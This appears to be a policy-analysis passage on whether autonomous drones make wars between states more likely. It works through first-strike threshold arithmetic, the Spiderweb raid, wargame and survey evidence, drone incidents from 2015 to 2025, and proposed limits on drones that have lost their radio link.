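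The formula leaves out the harm a government would suffer for striking first, such as sanctions and the loss of allies. If that harm came to 30, the threshold in the second row would rise from 0.6 to 120 ÷ 150, or 0.8. If it exceeded *A*, even certainty that the rival would attack would not justify a first strike. A government that considers its rival's attack almost certain may give this harm little weight, but the prospect of it helps explain why weak states rarely attack strong ones merely because they feel vulnerable.

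Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous swarms give an attacker an unusually large advantage. Swarms are cheap, put few of the attacker's soldiers at risk and can come from many directions at once, which makes them hard to stop. They concede that none of these properties alone would be new to military planners, and base their argument on the combination. In *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, Johnson expects the same combination to create "use-them-or-lose-them" situations between nuclear powers.

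### How alarms and fear push governments to the threshold

A single alarm can raise a government's estimate of the chance of attack above a threshold of 0.6 but leave it well below one of 0.9. Suppose officials put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent. Their warning system raises an alarm before 90 per cent of real attacks, but also 5 per cent of the time when no attack is coming. An alarm is 18 times as likely if an attack is coming, so it raises the estimate from 10 to 67 per cent. If *A* is 60, the government now has a reason to strike, although one such alarm in three is false.

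If stray drones made false alarms four times as common, the same alarm would raise the estimate only to 33 per cent. Frequent errors can therefore calm a crisis, but only if officials know how frequent they are. If officials still assumed the old error rate, they would believe each alarm as much as before while receiving twice as many in total.

Each government also has to consider what the other is thinking. Suppose each believes there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has already decided to attack. If the rival has not, it will attack only if it puts the chance of being attacked above some threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent. An incident then raises both governments' estimates of the chance of being attacked to 62 per cent. Each reasons that there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival's threshold is below 62 per cent, so its own estimate rises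 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68 per cent. Repeating the calculation gives 92 per cent and then 100 per cent. If the incident had raised the estimates only to 58 per cent, the same reasoning would have lowered them to 52, then 28 and finally 20 per cent.

When thresholds lie around 0.6, a small difference in the first alarm therefore determines whether the governments go to war or calm down. If a surprise attack brought less advantage and thresholds lay between 0.8 and 1, both governments would calm down even after an alarm that raised their estimates to 95 per cent. Real leaders don't work through these steps, but they can be caught in the same mutual fear as Schelling's householder and burglar. Speed matters because a government with only ten minutes may not discover that the alarm was false, as it could in a day.

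Steps that a government takes to protect itself can also raise its rival's estimate of the chance of an attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) lists what a nuclear-armed state might do if it feared a fast disarming attack: put its forces on higher alert, automate part of the launch process, adopt a doctrine of attacking first, or let field commanders fire without asking. If 20 commanders had such permission and each had a 2 per cent chance of using it by mistake during a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 33 per cent. The rival would have to add this risk to its estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack.

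### Using force when no crew is at risk

Reaction chains and fear of surprise can cause wars that neither government wanted at the start of the crisis. Weapons without crews could also lead a government to start a fight it would otherwise have avoided. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that leaders are restrained by the political damage they suffer when their own soldiers die. If machines replace the soldiers, leaders face less political risk in ordering a limited attack, and rivals of similar strength may fight more small conflicts, any of which could grow.

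They assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous systems obey the laws of war and kill no more civilians than soldiers do. Better software would therefore not remove the danger, and could increase it by making the weapons more attractive. If autonomous weapons cut the deaths in each conflict by 60 per cent but conflicts became more than two and a half times as frequent, total deaths would still rise. Whether leaders behave this way is an empirical question, and Altmann and Sauer cite a wargame as evidence that they do.

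Lower losses in war can also increase the pressure to strike first. If *C* falls from 90 to 40 while *A* stays at 60, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4, as in the last row of the table. But an army without crews may also lose less when a rival surprises it. If both *C* and *A* halve, to 45 and 30, the threshold stays at 0.6. The dangerous case is a country that can attack with cheap drones but still depends on a few expensive and exposed aircraft, because it would lose fewer lives in a war but could lose as much as before in a surprise attack.

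### Spiderweb and Russia's bombers

Ukraine's Security Service gave the clearest demonstration of such a surprise attack on 1 June 2025. NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, counts 117 FPV drones, each with a range of at most 10 to 20 km. Local Russian truck drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, took them to within 5 to 10 km of airbases that Russia had considered out of reach. The roofs of the drones' wooden containers opened by remote control, the drones flew out, and the trucks self-destructed. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), the plan covered five bases. The drones damaged or destroyed aircraft at four, and the load meant for the fifth, Ukrainka, exploded on the way.

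Estimates of the damage differ widely. Scroll.media's *Spider’s Web* repeats the Security Service's claim of 41 aircraft worth more than $7 billion, or 34 per cent of Russia's strategic aircraft. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* also reports that more than 40 aircraft were struck, including Tu-95MS and Tu-22M3 bombers. American officials told Reuters that week that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. A satellite image in Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) shows damaged Tu-95s at the Belaya base, which confirms some of the losses. Even by the American count, Ukraine used only about six small drones for each aircraft it hit.

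Autonomy helped the drones reach the bases, but people chose which aircraft to attack. CEPA, a Washington research institute, reports that the drones used ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, to fly routes that Ukrainian operators had programmed in advance. The operators then steered for fuel tanks, wing roots and other weak points that planners had marked. The videos suggest that operators took manual control at the last waypoint over a network link, according to Lawfare, an American security and law publication. Lawfare adds that the launches were spaced out, which would have been unnecessary if software could have finished the attack alone.

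Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb* argues instead that the drones' movements looked like machine decisions and that there were probably no operators near the bases. The absence of nearby operators is weak evidence of autonomy, because a pilot can fly a drone from far away over a network link. Image-recognition software may still have helped in the last seconds of flight. CEPA considers this possible but found no direct evidence of it. According to Just Security, the drones had enough onboard software to adjust their path after losing the signal. Neither function amounts to choosing which aircraft to attack.

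The raid clearly raised *A* for bombers parked in the open, but much less for Russia's nuclear forces as a whole. Most of Russia's nuclear warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, and a drone with a few kilograms of explosive cannot break open a missile silo. If bombers account for a fifth of the strategic force's value and a surprise attack destroys a third of them, Russia would lose about 7 per cent of that value. If losing the entire force would add 100 to the cost of war, the attack would add 7, and with *C* at 90 the threshold would be 0.93.

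A government under attack might not do this calculation calmly, because it would not know whether the raid was the whole attack or the beginning of a larger one. RAND describes an imaginary war in the Baltics around 2030 in which NATO uses autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO wants to expel an invading force, but Moscow thinks the strikes are the start of an attempt to disable its nuclear arsenal, because some of the same networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Cheap drones can already reach nuclear-related targets. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone attack damaged a radar near Armavir, in southern Russia, that detects incoming nuclear missiles.

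Russia can reduce *A* by building shelters and spreading its bombers over more bases. Doing this in peacetime would make the next crisis safer, but if Russia waited until the crisis, rivals might see bombers leaving their usual bases and conclude that it was preparing to attack. Spiderweb depended on the trucks going undetected, and a repeat would too, but more onboard autonomy would make it more dangerous because all the drones could attack at once instead of in turn and jamming the network would no longer stop them.

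### Slow drones and scattered forces

Critics reject different parts of the instability argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) sets out many of their replies alongside his own earlier warning and concludes that the evidence is still too limited to choose between them. He writes mainly about nuclear forces, but several of the replies are even stronger for cheap drones.

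One reply is that the victim of a surprise attack would have time to react. Software can make decisions in milliseconds, but a propeller-driven Geran takes five hours to fly 900 km. In that time, bomber crews could take off, air defences could prepare, and leaders could telephone the other capital. If five hours of warning saved five-sixths of what a surprise attack would otherwise destroy, *A* would fall from 60 to 10 and the threshold would return to 0.9. Nuclear powers have lived for more than 60 years with ballistic missiles, which arrive in 10 to 30 minutes.

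The reply works only if the drones come from far away and someone detects them soon after launch. At 60 km/h, a drone launched from a truck 5 to 10 km from an airbase arrives in 5 to 10 minutes. Rivals who share a border, or whose ships carry drones near each other's ports, may have little more time than that. Long flight times reduce the benefit of a surprise attack with Gerans, but not of one with drones already hidden near their targets.

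Faster machines can also give leaders more time to think. If a warning arrives 20 minutes before impact and analysts need 12 minutes to interpret it, leaders have eight minutes left. If software and one human check take two minutes, leaders have 18. In their 2019 paper, Horowitz and his colleagues add that better surveillance could reassure a government that no attack is coming, and that a rival that knows it is being watched has less hope of surprise. They caution, however, that even if automation helps when one side uses it, it may do harm when both sides react at machine speed.

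Another reply is that a rival cannot destroy a cheap, scattered force in one strike, so *A* is small. Suppose a country spreads 3,000 drones evenly across 300 sites. If an attacker finds 60 per cent of the sites and destroys 80 per cent of the drones there, 1,560 drones survive, enough for a large counterattack. The country can therefore wait for proof that an attack is real. Nuclear forces are even harder to eliminate, because the attacker has to find every mobile missile and submarine at almost the same time, and one surviving weapon can destroy a city. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke*, argues more generally that some uses of new military technology strengthen the defence and reduce governments' fear of each other.

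This is probably the best of the replies for an army that consists largely of cheap drones. It doesn't cover the large aircraft, radars and fuel depots that most armies also need, the kind of target Ukraine attacked in Spiderweb. Whether cheap drones raise or lower *A* therefore depends on what a country could lose in the first hour. Scattering also has a drawback, because a government may have to let more local commanders decide when to fire.

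### Leaders who stay in charge

Even if two swarms fought each other, national leaders would still have to decide whether to go to war. Horowitz argues that leaders avoid limiting their own choices, especially over nuclear weapons, so it would be strange for them to hand that decision to software. They can accept the loss of 50 drones, call it a malfunction and negotiate. The political scientist Dan Reiter found in 1995 that only three interstate wars since 1816 had begun mainly because one side feared an imminent attack, which suggests that governments usually hold back even when they are afraid. If these arguments are right, drones could still set off a chain of reactions, but the exchange of fire would not by itself amount to a war.

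Defenders of the instability argument answer that leaders do not see the battlefield directly. Leys (2018) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that leaders get their information and military options from commanders who work closely with autonomous systems. If software has classified a clash as an attack, a president may be asked to choose between retaliation and further losses without being told that the first shot was a mistake. RAND adds that fighting may move faster than political decisions, so a ceasefire order could arrive after the clash has destroyed the forces it was meant to save. Human authority over war is therefore a strong safeguard only when leaders have time and independent information.

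The last reply is that the danger itself gives armed forces a reason for restraint, because they have little use for a weapon that might attack their own side or start a war nobody ordered. Horowitz points to strict American testing and to the Pentagon's 2022 commitment to keep people involved in all actions critical to a nuclear decision. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* similarly argues that armies use conventional weapons within a larger process that has its own checks, and it judges the real risk of the commonly feared accidents to be low. If these arguments are right, governments will not give software the control that a runaway exchange requires.

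Fear of losing control can also deter the first limited attack. Suppose a government would gain 10 from a strike but lose 300 if it led to war, and the chance of war is 5 per cent. The expected loss from war is 15, which is more than the gain, so the strike isn't worth making. By this reasoning, leaders are less willing to enter a crisis when weapons make it harder to control. Schelling pointed out that a government can also take such a risk deliberately, to frighten its rival into giving way.

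Leaders will be this cautious only if they know the risk exists. If leaders in the example put the chance of war at 1 per cent, their expected loss would be 3 and they would order the strike. Horowitz expects this kind of overconfidence while a technology is new, followed by a period in which people trust it too little. In his view, nuclear powers that are confident their forces would survive an attack have little reason to risk dangerous automation, but those that doubt it may accept the risk because they fear losing the ability to retaliate.

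## What wargames, surveys and real crises show about escalation

Researchers cannot experiment on real crises, so they study whether drones make crises worse by putting officers and officials in hypothetical scenarios. In a wargame, a team gets a scenario, a role and a time limit, and researchers record its decisions. In a survey experiment, people read versions of a story that differ in one detail, such as whether a lost aircraft had a pilot, and researchers compare their answers. Neither method can reproduce the pressure of a real crisis, but both let researchers change one factor and hold the rest constant.

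### A wargame with autonomous weapons

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame about a conventional conflict in which the players' forces included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. This supports the argument that automatic forces can start fighting faster than their owners can stop them.

The players also put their systems on different autonomous settings to show resolve. This is the deliberate risk-taking that Schelling described. But a rival cannot see the setting, so a government has to announce it and be believed. If the message fails, the government has accepted a higher risk of accidental war without deterring anyone.

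RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing them with uncrewed systems may not look like a weaker commitment. Both could be true if rivals worry about killing a crew, while allies care mainly about how much firepower they can count on.

This is thin evidence. RAND, which calls the study exploratory, ran only one game, so there was no comparison game with slower, human-controlled weapons. Players might have escalated in that game too. The outcome of any such game also depends on how its designers expect future weapons to behave.

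A later tabletop game, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, dealt with the uncrewed aircraft, boats and small submarines that the United States and China plan to send into the Pacific. Breaking Defense reports that the game led to a call for Washington to take the lead on rules to prevent collisions between these craft, out of concern that a collision could escalate even with nobody aboard.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

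In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran a more controlled test. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played the planning staff of an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to the same incident. Katunia, a fictional country in a territorial dispute with an American ally, had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft in the ally's airspace. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died.

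All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes, and one of them agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". These four teams proposed diplomatic protests, a show of force, a higher state of alert or further flights.

Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that those three would all have drawn the crewed aircraft is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent, because there are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven.

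The teams could have been responding to the deaths or to the attack on a crewed aircraft. To separate the two, Lin-Greenberg gave a similar story to 158 US officers and varied whether the pilot died, was captured or came home safely. Each officer chose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

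Three of the four teams that lost a drone worried about looking weak. One planned to send fighter escorts with its next drones and threatened force if Katunia fired again. Escorts would put pilots within range of the same missiles, so a restrained response to the first loss could make a second one more dangerous. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could bring a stronger response, especially from a country with few drones.

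His wargames have other limits. The players worked for the American armed forces or the Defense Department, and officers usually advise on such decisions rather than make them. No team played Katunia, so it never responded to the players' moves. The players also knew that nobody would die if they chose badly.

### More incidents, each less dangerous

Milder responses to drone losses make war less likely only if losses do not become much more common. Lin-Greenberg reports another wargame in which players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* summarises his later view that drones also make leaders more willing to start confrontations, so conflicts become more frequent but generally less intense.

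These effects can cancel out. Suppose a country makes 100 crewed flights a year near a rival, which shoots down one of them, and each loss has a 20 per cent chance of leading to airstrikes. That averages 0.2 rounds of airstrikes a year. The country then switches to drones and makes 400 flights a year, and the rival shoots down one in 50, or eight a year. If each loss now has a 2 per cent chance of leading to airstrikes, the average falls to 0.16. At 3 per cent, it rises to 0.24, even though each loss is almost seven times less likely to lead to airstrikes than before.

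Wargames can suggest whether leaders would respond more mildly to a lost drone, but they are poor at estimating how many extra flights and shoot-downs would follow over several years. Lin-Greenberg's finding that drone losses provoke less retaliation therefore doesn't contradict the warning that uncrewed weapons cause more crises.

### Do people excuse a machine's mistake?

In survey experiments reported in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022), American national security experts thought an accident that killed American troops was more deserving of retaliation when it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than when it involved only human operators. A government whose drone has killed people by mistake might therefore make retaliation more likely by blaming the software. The experts may have blamed the rival for using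 a weapon it could not control, or expected a faulty program to make the same mistake again.

The same experts were less likely to favour military action when AI rather than people had analysed the intelligence. Automation could therefore make a government more cautious about acting on its own warnings and less forgiving of a rival's accidents.

Other research finds no difference in how harshly people blame humans and machines. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies of situations involving both humans and autonomous machines, and found that people blamed whichever one had broken a norm. In the third study, more blame for one meant less for the other.

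That last result suggests blaming software could protect the soldier who launched the drone. It may not protect the soldier's government, because the state that was hit can hold the government responsible for both the soldier and the software. The two sets of results do not really conflict, because blaming someone for an error is different from wanting to bomb a rival over it. Neither study found that people excuse machines more readily than humans.

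Most surveys of the general public ask people about weapons used by their own side. *Algorithmic Aversion?* found that Americans' attitudes to autonomous weapons depend significantly on whether they think the weapons make more errors than human-operated ones. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, tested how much Americans blame drone operators when a mistake kills civilians. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a 2026 study of several countries, notes that earlier experiments almost all used American respondents and often described terrorist targets, which may inflate approval. A crisis would depend more on how people reacted to another country's drones, for example how Romanians reacted to a foreign drone that hit a block of flats in Romania.

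Putting AI in charge can also slow people down. Christopher Whyte, a researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals, according to the university. He compared crises with no AI, with AI as an adviser, and with AI that could make decisions itself. Participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge, but behaved much as they would in a traditional crisis when it was only a tactical aid. Hesitation helps if the weapons do not fire until people decide, but if they keep fighting in the meantime, as RAND's wargame suggests they might, it leaves more of the decisions to the software.

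### What carries over from remotely piloted drones

Lin-Greenberg's Predator had a pilot on the ground, so his results show how people respond when nobody is aboard an aircraft, whatever controls it. Losing an autonomous reconnaissance drone would also leave no dead or captured crew, so that part of the calming effect should carry over. It may be stronger for a drone that costs $2,000 instead of $4 million.

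Other parts carry over less well. A Predator's operators can usually tell their government where it was when they lost it, but a drone without a communications link may leave no such record. The government might then doubt its own account and become more cautious, or it might accept a wrong account from commanders who want to respond.

Lin-Greenberg's main wargame applies less well to one-way attack drones. An army that launches a Geran expects to lose it, so shooting it down gives the army little reason to retaliate. Most stray drones in Romania and Poland were also built to attack or to act as decoys. For these drones, the important question is how the country they enter or hit will respond. The wargame did not test this, but the accident described in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's survey comes closer.

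### The Global Hawk, June 2019

Two shootdowns in 2015 closely resembled Lin-Greenberg's experiment. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Moscow publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia responded with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two losses also differed in other ways. One of the jet's crew died, and Moscow had never admitted that the drone was Russian, which was easier to deny without a crew.

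The best-known American case began on 20 June 2019, when an Iranian missile destroyed a US Navy Global Hawk near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States had already blamed Iran for attacks on tankers in the area. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, while the United States said it was over international waters. An Iranian commander said that a crewed American aircraft with about 35 people aboard was flying nearby, and that Iran chose not to shoot at it. If so, the drone was a more attractive target because it had no crew, and its loss was less provocative for the same reason.

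Donald Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile sites, then called them off shortly before they were due. He said the strikes might have killed 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of a drone. He also said that having someone aboard would have made "a big, big difference". The United States instead carried out a cyberattack and imposed more sanctions. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident did not start a broader war because the aircraft was a drone.

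Events six months later support that view. In December 2019 rockets killed an American contractor in Iraq, and within two days US aircraft bombed the Iran-backed militia that Washington held responsible. The president and the rivalry were the same as in June, but this time an American had died. Still, the restraint in June was weak. Officials had thought the loss of a drone serious enough to prepare strikes, and if the president had cancelled them an hour later, it would probably have been too late.

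Autonomy played almost no part in the incident. A Global Hawk largely follows a programmed route, but operators on the ground monitor it and can change its course. An Iranian crew fired the missile, and Trump had most of a day to decide how to respond.

### The MQ-9 over the Black Sea, March 2023

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea. According to the US military, the jets poured fuel on the drone several times, and then one of them hit its propeller. The drone's operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact, blamed the crash on a sharp manoeuvre by the drone, and said it had flown into an area that Moscow had closed to other aircraft.

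The United States called the behaviour reckless and summoned the Russian ambassador, but took no military action. The two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, and the Pentagon then published video from the drone's camera. The video made Russia's denial less believable and let the United States respond without force. American reconnaissance flights over the Black Sea soon resumed.

The incident stopped there for several reasons. The collision had put only a Russian pilot in danger, and both governments had spent a year trying to keep their forces from fighting each other over Ukraine. Human pilots controlled the MQ-9 remotely and flew the fighters that forced it down. The case shows that a drone loss need not escalate, but it offers little evidence about what would have happened if the MQ-9 had defended itself automatically.

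Governments have also kept incidents involving crewed aircraft from escalating. In September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance aircraft carrying up to 30 people over the same sea. The missile missed, and Britain publicly accepted Russia's explanation of a technical fault. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed 31 people. The United States sent a large force to the region but did not strike. Some of the restraint after the Global Hawk and MQ-9 losses may therefore have had nothing to do with the aircraft being uncrewed.

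### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 included the first large exchange of drones between nuclear-armed states. An attack by gunmen, not the use of drones, led to the fighting. On 22 April the gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and Pakistan said it shot down several Indian aircraft. India later admitted losses but did not say how many.

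Drones then became a large part of the fighting. On 8 May Pakistan said it had shot down 25 Harops, Israeli-made loitering munitions that India had sent over several cities. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones toward 36 places that night. These numbers come from governments at war and are hard to check. On 10 May both sides attacked airbases with missiles, and that afternoon their senior military operations officers agreed by telephone to stop fighting. American officials had been urging both governments to stop, and Washington claimed credit for the ceasefire. India said the two countries had settled it directly.

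Drones may have helped limit the fighting. After the air battle of 7 May, each side could attack without sending pilots across the border, so neither had to respond to the capture or death of a pilot. But drones also spread the fighting to more places. India said the Pakistani drones were probably testing its air defences, and a government that detects such a test may expect a larger attack. The missile strikes on airbases came less than two days later, but the timing does not show whether the drones delayed those strikes or made them more likely.

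The Harop is more autonomous than a Predator because it can home in on a radar's signals by itself, though an operator can also choose a target through its camera. No public evidence shows which mode India used. India also credited Akashteer, an automated network that combines radar tracks and helps assign targets to air-defence units. People made the decisions to launch the missile strikes and to agree to the ceasefire, and neither government has blamed any step in the escalation on a software error.

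*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) counts India and Pakistan among the cases with a high risk of drawing in great powers, because they now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. Outside pressure seems to have helped end the fighting in May 2025, but the same ties to great powers could widen a longer war.

### When a drone is the intruder

A country may respond more forcefully when a foreign drone enters its territory than when it loses one of its own. *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis*, by Woodhams and Borrie, describes an incursion in December 2017, when an unarmed Indian drone crossed the disputed border with China after its operators lost control. China protested that India had invaded its airspace, India explained the fault, and diplomats settled the matter.

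In February 2018 Israel responded to an Iranian drone with airstrikes in Syria and lost an F-16 fighter during them, so an incident that began with an uncrewed aircraft soon put crews at risk. Israel struck Syrian forces again that July after a Syrian drone entered its airspace.

If a drone kills people, its lack of a crew gives the victims' government no reason for restraint. A drone attack in January 2024 killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The United States blamed Iran-backed militias and hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The Global Hawk case would have been a poor basis for predicting that response because nobody died in it.

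### Why calm outcomes prove little

None of these cases became a war between great powers, but the danger could still be considerable. Suppose a drone loss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war in ordinary times and a 1 in 10 chance in a severe crisis. A record of 20 losses in ordinary times would then have a 98 per cent chance of including no wars. A government that relied on this record in a severe crisis would underestimate the danger a hundredfold.

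Governments also influence which cases enter the record. They may keep drones away from a border when they think a loss would be dangerous, or hide losses they do not want to respond to. Lin-Greenberg correctly replies that states do use drones against strong rivals and over important interests, but peacetime patrols near a rival differ from flights in the hours before an expected attack.

Some calm outcomes also depended on one person. Horowitz recalls that when a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack in 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Another officer might have passed on the warning. Kempkey and colleagues similarly argue that Cold War proxy conflicts did not grow into direct great-power wars because a high risk was managed successfully, though sometimes only barely. They note that leaders at the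 time usually had hours to decide.

More wargames would help, but experts are hard to recruit, so researchers have started to use language models as simulated players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared such models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Simulated players can produce thousands of results, but these are useful for predicting a crisis only if the models make the choices people would. Resnick Samotin (2026) writes that knowledge of how soldiers work with AI is also limited.

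### Why the findings differ

The calming and inflaming findings mostly concern different events.

| Evidence | Event | Result | Who controlled the weapon or decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg, main wargame and survey | Own drone shot down | Milder response | People, remotely |
| Global Hawk and MQ-9 | Own drone lost | No military strikes | People, remotely |
| VCU simulations | AI in charge during a crisis | Hesitation | Software |
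| Lin-Greenberg, further wargame | Chance to shoot down a rival's drone | More willingness to shoot | People |
| Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg | Rival's AI weapon kills troops by accident | More support for retaliation | AI-enabled weapon |
| RAND wargame | Fighting with autonomous weapons | Unintended escalation | Software, at varying settings |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Drone attacks alongside other strikes | Three days of escalation, then a ceasefire | People, as far as is known |

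In the first two rows, a government lost a machine, nobody died, and people had time to discuss the response. In Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's survey, the accident had killed troops, and the experts favoured retaliation more when the rival's weapon used AI. In RAND's wargame, escalation followed when the weapons acted quickly. Autonomy probably matters most when weapons can act that fast. A remotely piloted drone that kills soldiers can also provoke retaliation, but it cannot start an exchange of fire until its operator decides to shoot.

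There is stronger evidence for the calming effect than for the inflammatory one, but it comes from a situation that differs from the one theorists fear most. Lin-Greenberg compared teams that faced the same incident with different aircraft, while the case for inflammation depends more on theory and on a single exploratory game. The Forge's *Autonomous and automated weapon systems and traditional dynamics conflict escalation* describes a CNA report predicting that automated systems would be escalatory as largely conceptual and lacking empirical cases.

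A fairer test would give many teams the same border clash and vary three details independently: whether an operator or software fired the first shot, whether anyone died, and whether the team had five minutes or an hour to respond. Researchers already have some of the tools for this. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) changed the rules of a commercial wargame to include remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. They studied how well the vehicles fought, but a similar game could test whether the players' governments would go to war over a vehicle's mistake.

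## Keeping human control when the radio link is gone

Jamming is the main reason armies let drones finish an attack alone, and it also cuts off the person who could stop that attack. Without a radio link, people can control a drone only through the limits they set before launch.

Diplomats have been drafting such limits for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 the convention's group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A later working draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, adds a cap on the number of attacks, a defined perimeter, and a way to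 deactivate the weapon or make it self-destruct. It would also bar a weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits, for example by learning in flight.

### What each limit prevents and costs

A permitted area is a shape on a map that planners load into the autopilot. The drone compares its computed position with the shape and arms its warhead only when it is inside. This prevents attacks on a neighbouring country or a town behind the front, provided the computed position is accurate. However, a truck that drives out of the area escapes, and an enemy who learns where the boundary runs can park just beyond it. Spoofing defeats the limit by giving the drone a false position to check against the shape.

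A time limit makes the drone disarm or destroy itself after a set number of minutes. This also limits its range, because it cannot fly farther than its ground speed multiplied by its flying time. Spoofing cannot extend this limit if the timer runs on the drone's own clock, and even a cheap quartz clock drifts by only a second or two a day. If the timer relies on satellite signals, a spoofer can falsify the time. The limit wastes drones that meet a headwind or detour around jammers, and it rules out waiting for hours beside a road. Fuel sets a cruder time limit, and the Gerberas that reached Poland carried extra tanks that extended it.

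A target list restricts the drone to objects that its software labels as certain types, such as tanks or radar vehicles. This keeps the drone from attacking a bus if the software labels the bus correctly, but the army gives up every useful target that isn't on the list. The list also doesn't prevent attacks in the wrong country if spoofing leads the drone there. Poland and Ukraine both operate German-made Leopard 2 tanks, so a Russian drone that hunts Leopards in Ukraine would also attack one in Poland. A cap on the number of attacks matters only for drones that can attack more than once, such as those that drop several bombs and naval drones with guns.

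Designers can also make a drone land or destroy itself when it loses its link, so that it never continues unsupervised, but an enemy jammer then stops every drone it reaches. Suppose jamming cuts off 40 per cent of an army's drones before their operators have chosen a target. If those drones all land or destroy themselves, the army needs two-thirds more drones to make the same number of attacks (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67). If the drones land intact, the enemy also gets their software and explosives. A grace period of 30 seconds would save drones that lose the link only briefly, but at 100 km/h each would fly about 830 metres unsupervised.

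A drone receiving spoofed navigation signals can still destroy itself, but it may do so somewhere unintended. If it tries to fly home instead, it will go to the wrong place. After a Ukrainian naval drone exploded in Constanța, Romania asked for naval drones that destroy themselves in safe areas, but this only works if the drone's position reading is accurate.

The strictest limit is to bar the drone from attacking until an operator confirms the target. This prevents the software from choosing a target alone, but the army again loses the 40 per cent of drones whose links fail early. If the operator confirms a target before the link fails, terminal guidance can finish the attack, though nobody can then cancel it. If the drone's position is spoofed, the operator may see a real tank on the video but a false location on the map, and approve an attack in the wrong country. An enemy who has copied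 the radio protocol might also send a false confirmation, unless the drone checks each command against a secret key.

### A false position near a border

Suppose an army wants a drone to hunt supply trucks in a permitted area 10 km wide. The area's western edge lies 6 km east of the border with a neutral state, and the army launches the drone from 60 km east of the border. On the way, a spoofer starts feeding the drone a position 10 km east of its true one, so the autopilot flies 10 km too far west. When the drone computes that it has reached the western edge, it is actually 4 km inside the neutral state. Forty per cent of the strip it then searches lies across the border, and the warhead stays armed throughout because the drone's computed position is always inside the permitted area.

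Planners could allow for a shift of 10 km by keeping the permitted area at least 10 km from the border, which here means giving up 4 km of the search area. On the Danube, the same rule would bar Russian drones from attacking the port of Izmail, because Romania is just across the river. Russia would be very unlikely to accept that, and Ukraine could then protect anything it wanted by putting it within 10 km of the border.

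The drone could also check the satellite position against an estimate from its inertial sensors. If that estimate can be wrong by up to 10 per cent of the distance flown since the last reliable position, then after 20 km the true position must lie within 2 km of it, and a sudden jump of 10 km is clearly false. But a spoofer could move the position a little at a time, and if the software accepted each small shift as a new starting point, the error would build up without triggering the check.

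A more cautious program would ignore satellite signals wherever spoofing is likely and arm the warhead only if every position the drone could be in lay inside the permitted area. In this example, if the drone lost reliable signals at launch, its position would be uncertain by almost 5 km in either direction by the middle of the area, so it could arm only in a strip about 200 metres wide. The enemy could therefore keep it from arming in almost all of the area just by jamming, the problem autonomy was meant to solve. Matching camera images to the ground would cut the uncertainty to a small fraction of that, but only over terrain the software can recognise.

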